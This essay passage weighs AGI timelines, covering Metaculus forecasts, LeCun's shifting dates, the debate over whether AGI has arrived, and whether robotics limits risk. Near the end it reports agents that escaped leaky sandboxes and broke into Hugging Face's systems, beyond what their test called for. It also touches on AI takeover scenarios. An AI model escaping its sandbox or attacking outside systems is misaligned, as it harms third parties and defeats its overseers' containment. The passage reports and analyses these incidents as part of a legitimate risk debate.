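The robot requirement doesn't explain all of the difference, since the stricter question also has a harder Turing test. But when GPT-4o and o3 were leading models, Longterm Wiki listed robotics and coding as the areas where AI lagged most. Models can now complete programming tasks that take skilled people more than a day, so robotics is the one of those two areas where AI still lags.

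Metaculus also asks how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence, and the median answer is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the machine that can build a model car. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the stricter question. Still, this order makes sense only if the forecasters picture a superintelligence without the robotic hands to assemble a model car.

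These medians also move a lot. The median for the stricter question was about mid-2030 when Longterm Wiki described it, June 2033 in late October 2025, and November 2030 in 2026. When quoting a Metaculus date, it therefore helps to give both the question and the day the date was looked up.

An older survey shows that wording can affect forecasts even more than robots do. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people. The combined forecast reached even odds in 2047 when the question was about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, but not until 2116 when it was about machines being able to do every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year gap therefore can't reflect a consistent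 view of the technology. Perhaps people thought of surgeons and priests when they read "every occupation" and of something smaller when they read "every task".

The same researchers expected a machine to install the electrical wiring in a new house years before one solved a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, when household robots were still learning to put dishes away reliably.

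### LeCun's dates

Most of LeCun's forecasts for human-level AI give only the earliest it could arrive. In April 2017 he said it was decades away (Castellanos 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). By about June 2023 he was saying years or perhaps decades, and Verdict quotes him calling warnings that it was imminent "preposterously ridiculous". That December he ruled out the next five years and said he expected machines as intelligent as a cat or a dog to come first (The Decoder, *LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*).

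His estimates then varied. In April 2024 he told an audience in London that machines would eventually surpass people, but that "it's gonna take a while", according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024). In October he thought it might take at least a decade, according to Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns*. Around January 2025, at the CES trade show, LeCun agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AGI was thousands of days away, but asked how many thousands. ETCentric's *CES* quotes him as saying that if the plan he was working on at Meta succeeded without obstacles, he didn't see AGI happening for five to six years (about two thousand days).

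In September 2026 he said that an intelligence greater than ours would probably emerge one day, but not in the next three years, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

| When he spoke | What he said | Earliest date this allows |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Decades away | about 2037 |
| December 2023 | Not in the next 5 years | end of 2028 |
| October 2024 | At least a decade | 2034 |
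| January 2025 | Not for 5 to 6 years, if his plan works | 2030 or 2031 |
| September 2026 | Not in the next 3 years | late 2029 |

Most of these statements are compatible, since something ten years away is also more than three years away. The 2025 answer gives an earlier date than the one from October 2024, but he was assuming that his own research would go well.

LeCun's most optimistic date, 2030 or 2031, is close to Legg's earliest date for full AGI, even though LeCun is known as a skeptic. LeCun also requires something Legg doesn't, an understanding of the physical world, which he considers essential to human intelligence. They disagree more about how to get there. LeCun called language models "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end", and his date depends on something else replacing them.

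### Has AGI already arrived?

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that AGI has arrived. They start from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that people should judge machines by the same kind of evidence they use for each other, which doesn't include looking inside someone's head to check for understanding.

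Chen and colleagues' evidence comes in three tiers, which Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The expert tier includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that leading models had met the first two, and that it would be unfair to insist on the third, since few people could meet it. Their case has since grown stronger, because some of the mathematics of late 2026 arguably belongs in the third tier.

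In one paragraph, they argue that demanding a body "reflects an anthropocentric bias", because people would call a bodiless alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They also point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking lost almost all movement without becoming less intelligent.

Hawking was about 21 when doctors diagnosed his disease, so he had spent two decades moving around. His case therefore doesn't count against Dreyfus's claim about development. The children with spinal muscular atrophy who never crawled or walked would have been a better example. The alien and the brain in a vat don't help either unless someone explains how they learned to think.

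Philosophers raised other objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Will Conner writes that people who require embodiment usually mean that a general intelligence has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not that it needs a human body. If so, software agents may already qualify. Daniel Story calls Chen and colleagues' argument "shifty" because it defines AGI by what humans can do, then treats bodily abilities as a human peculiarity that doesn't count. They can reply that their definition covers only cognitive tasks, but then they have to explain why catching a ball, which takes a good deal of prediction, isn't a cognitive task.

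Tim Maudlin objects to the definition itself. In principle, a gigantic table that listed a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent, so it must also matter how a system produces its replies. Maudlin is right about the table, but a language model can't be one, because there are far more possible conversations than atoms in the observable universe. It must be working its answers out somehow. Maudlin replies that an unintelligent system can do well without being that big, as language models do, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

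A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The two terms raise different expectations. A machine may be general, in that it can turn to almost any subject as a person can, without being the AGI that investors and governments are preparing for. Todd has the opposite worry, that if AGI is announced too early, people will see that life is much the same and conclude that AGI was never important.

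In July 2026, Andrew Gordon Wilson, who works on machine learning at New York University, said that AI had already passed AGI for problems that people can solve on paper. LeCun responded by pointing to what robots still can't do, and he made the same point again in Seoul in October. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he took these limits as evidence of a huge gap between understanding language and understanding the real world.

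Wilson limited his claim to problems on paper, so a robot's failure to clear a table does not refute it. Whether success on paper counts as "AGI" is a question about words, which the two sides could quickly settle by agreeing to say "AGI on paper" and "AGI with hands".

But LeCun also makes a factual claim, that robots fail because today's AI doesn't understand how the world works. If so, AI should also have trouble with on-screen tasks that require physical common sense. If robots fail mainly because they have poor hands and little data, a model could be excellent at everything except moving. One test would be to have someone who knows nothing about plumbing wear a camera and follow the model's instructions exactly to fix a leaking pipe. If the repair works, robots mostly lack sensorimotor skill; if not, the model didn't understand the job.

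Another factual question is whether current models can do ordinary jobs that don't require a robot. Early in 2026 Todd listed things that models did worse than almost everyone, such as organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or managing a vending machine while someone tries to scam them. A model can make phone calls and keep accounts without a body. If current models still fail at such jobs, they don't meet Legg's definition, whether or not general intelligence requires a body.

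### Could AI without a body solve robotics?

AI that can do anything at a computer can also do much of the work of robotics researchers, so the delay for physical work may not be fixed, though the table at the beginning treated it that way. Todd gives about a 25 percent chance that AI will automate AI research before 2029, and thinks fully general AI could follow soon after. He lists robotic manipulation as a separate milestone, along with AI that can produce its own chips, solar panels and software.

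There is some evidence that language models can help train robots. In a 2023 project called Eureka, researchers from NVIDIA and several universities had GPT-4 write the rules for scoring a simulated robot's performance. These rules led to better results than human experts' rules on 83 percent of 29 tasks. In a 2024 follow-up, a robot dog learned in simulation to balance on a yoga ball, and the physical robot could then do it too. People can already cook and tidy by remotely controlling cheap robots, so better software, which is what AI is best at producing, would improve the robots that exist now.

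The best reason for doubt is that someone still has to try the software on a robot. Suppose that 60 percent of the time in a robotics project goes on work at a computer and 40 percent on building things and running physical tests. If AI makes the computer work ten times faster, the project takes

0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46

of the original time. A 12-year delay shrinks to about five and a half years. If the computer work took no time at all, the delay would still be nearly five years, because physical tests would take as long as before.

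More robots would relieve this bottleneck. To be fairly sure that a robot breaks something less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a breakage. At ten minutes each, those attempts would take one robot three weeks of working day and night, but 100 robots could finish them in five hours. More robots would also collect data faster. Ten thousand robots working 16 hours a day would record 160,000 hours daily and match Generalist AI's collection of 270,000 hours in under two days. The obstacles would then be paying for the robots and finding 10,000 places where a clumsy robot can do useful work without hurting anybody.

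Simulation can replace some of the tests, but only where it is accurate. It works well for walking, which depends mostly on weight, friction and the shape of the ground. It works less well for soft or sticky objects and for touch, which Brooks considers the main thing missing for dexterity. AI could write better simulators, but it would need measurements of real cloth and fingertips to check them.

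Factories are a slower constraint. The world installs roughly 540,000 industrial robots a year. At that rate, building a billion robots for physical jobs would take more than 1,800 years. Even if production doubled every year, it would take about 11. But most definitions of AGI depend on what a machine *can* do, not how many copies exist, so a single laboratory robot that could do any manual job would be enough. Robot production therefore affects when AI changes physical work much more than when physical AGI arrives, although having fewer robots also means less training data, which could delay physical AGI.

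This holds even if language models are the wrong design for a robot's brain. Even if LeCun is right that they are a dead end, they can write code and run experiments for whoever builds the replacement, including his own company. A forecaster who expects AI to progress rapidly at computer work should therefore expect a shorter delay for robots. The 30-year row of the table is hard to reconcile with AI that does all computer work by 2028, unless physical tests turn out to be very slow or nobody pays for enough robots.

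### Does harm need a body?

LeCun also uses the limits of language models to argue that catastrophe is not an urgent concern. In September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, that these models are too limited to lead to human-like intelligence. Alliancy reports that he considers large-scale cyberattacks and bioterrorism by an AI unrealistic in the short term, and that he thinks only an AI more intelligent than people could create the dangers that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns about. He expects no such AI within three years. He wants governments to regulate uses of AI, such as in medicine and transport, rather than the technology itself.

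The weak step is the assumption that only superhuman intelligence could do great harm. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread between computers by itself, halted ports and factories, and caused damage that the US government estimated at about $10 billion. It had no body, no understanding of the physical world and little or no intelligence. An agent that is good at finding security holes in software could do more damage, even if it didn't understand how objects fall.

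Agents have already shown some of this ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there were other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer.

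LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". They were supposed to be in sandboxes (closed environments for testing software), but he said "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents totally preventable.

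He is probably right that better isolation would have stopped the agents. But his explanation is about who was at fault, and programs without bodies still got into real systems. It also makes safety depend on isolation that some of the world's richest AI companies failed to provide, even as agents keep getting better at finding flaws. His description also fits the agents' assignment better than their methods, since the test did not call for attacking an outside company.

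The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed OpenAI's management rather than the agents. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* notes that LeCun concluded from this diagnosis that there was nothing to fear, while Bessent concluded that the companies must answer for what happened.

A break-in is much less serious than human extinction, and people can expect AGI soon without expecting extinction. Metaculus forecasters give a 1 percent chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. However, they can't lose points for underestimating this risk, because nobody would be alive to be scored if extinction happened.

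LeCun's view of language models supports a narrower reassurance about biological weapons. Making one takes laboratory skill, and if much of that skill is not in any text, a model will help an amateur less than its exam results suggest. Robots matter even more for one of the milestones on Toner's list, an AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else. Such an AI would need machines that can run mines and power stations and repair themselves. Until those exist, an AI that got rid of people would soon lose its electricity. This doesn't rule out an AI doing enormous damage by accident, or on the instructions of people who don't care about the consequences.

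Alliancy notes that by LeCun's own reasoning, the systems to worry about would be the world models he plans to build. According to The Next Web, in 2024 he called his approach "objective-driven AI", meaning systems that pursue specific goals set by people. By his account, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also pursuing specific goals set by people.
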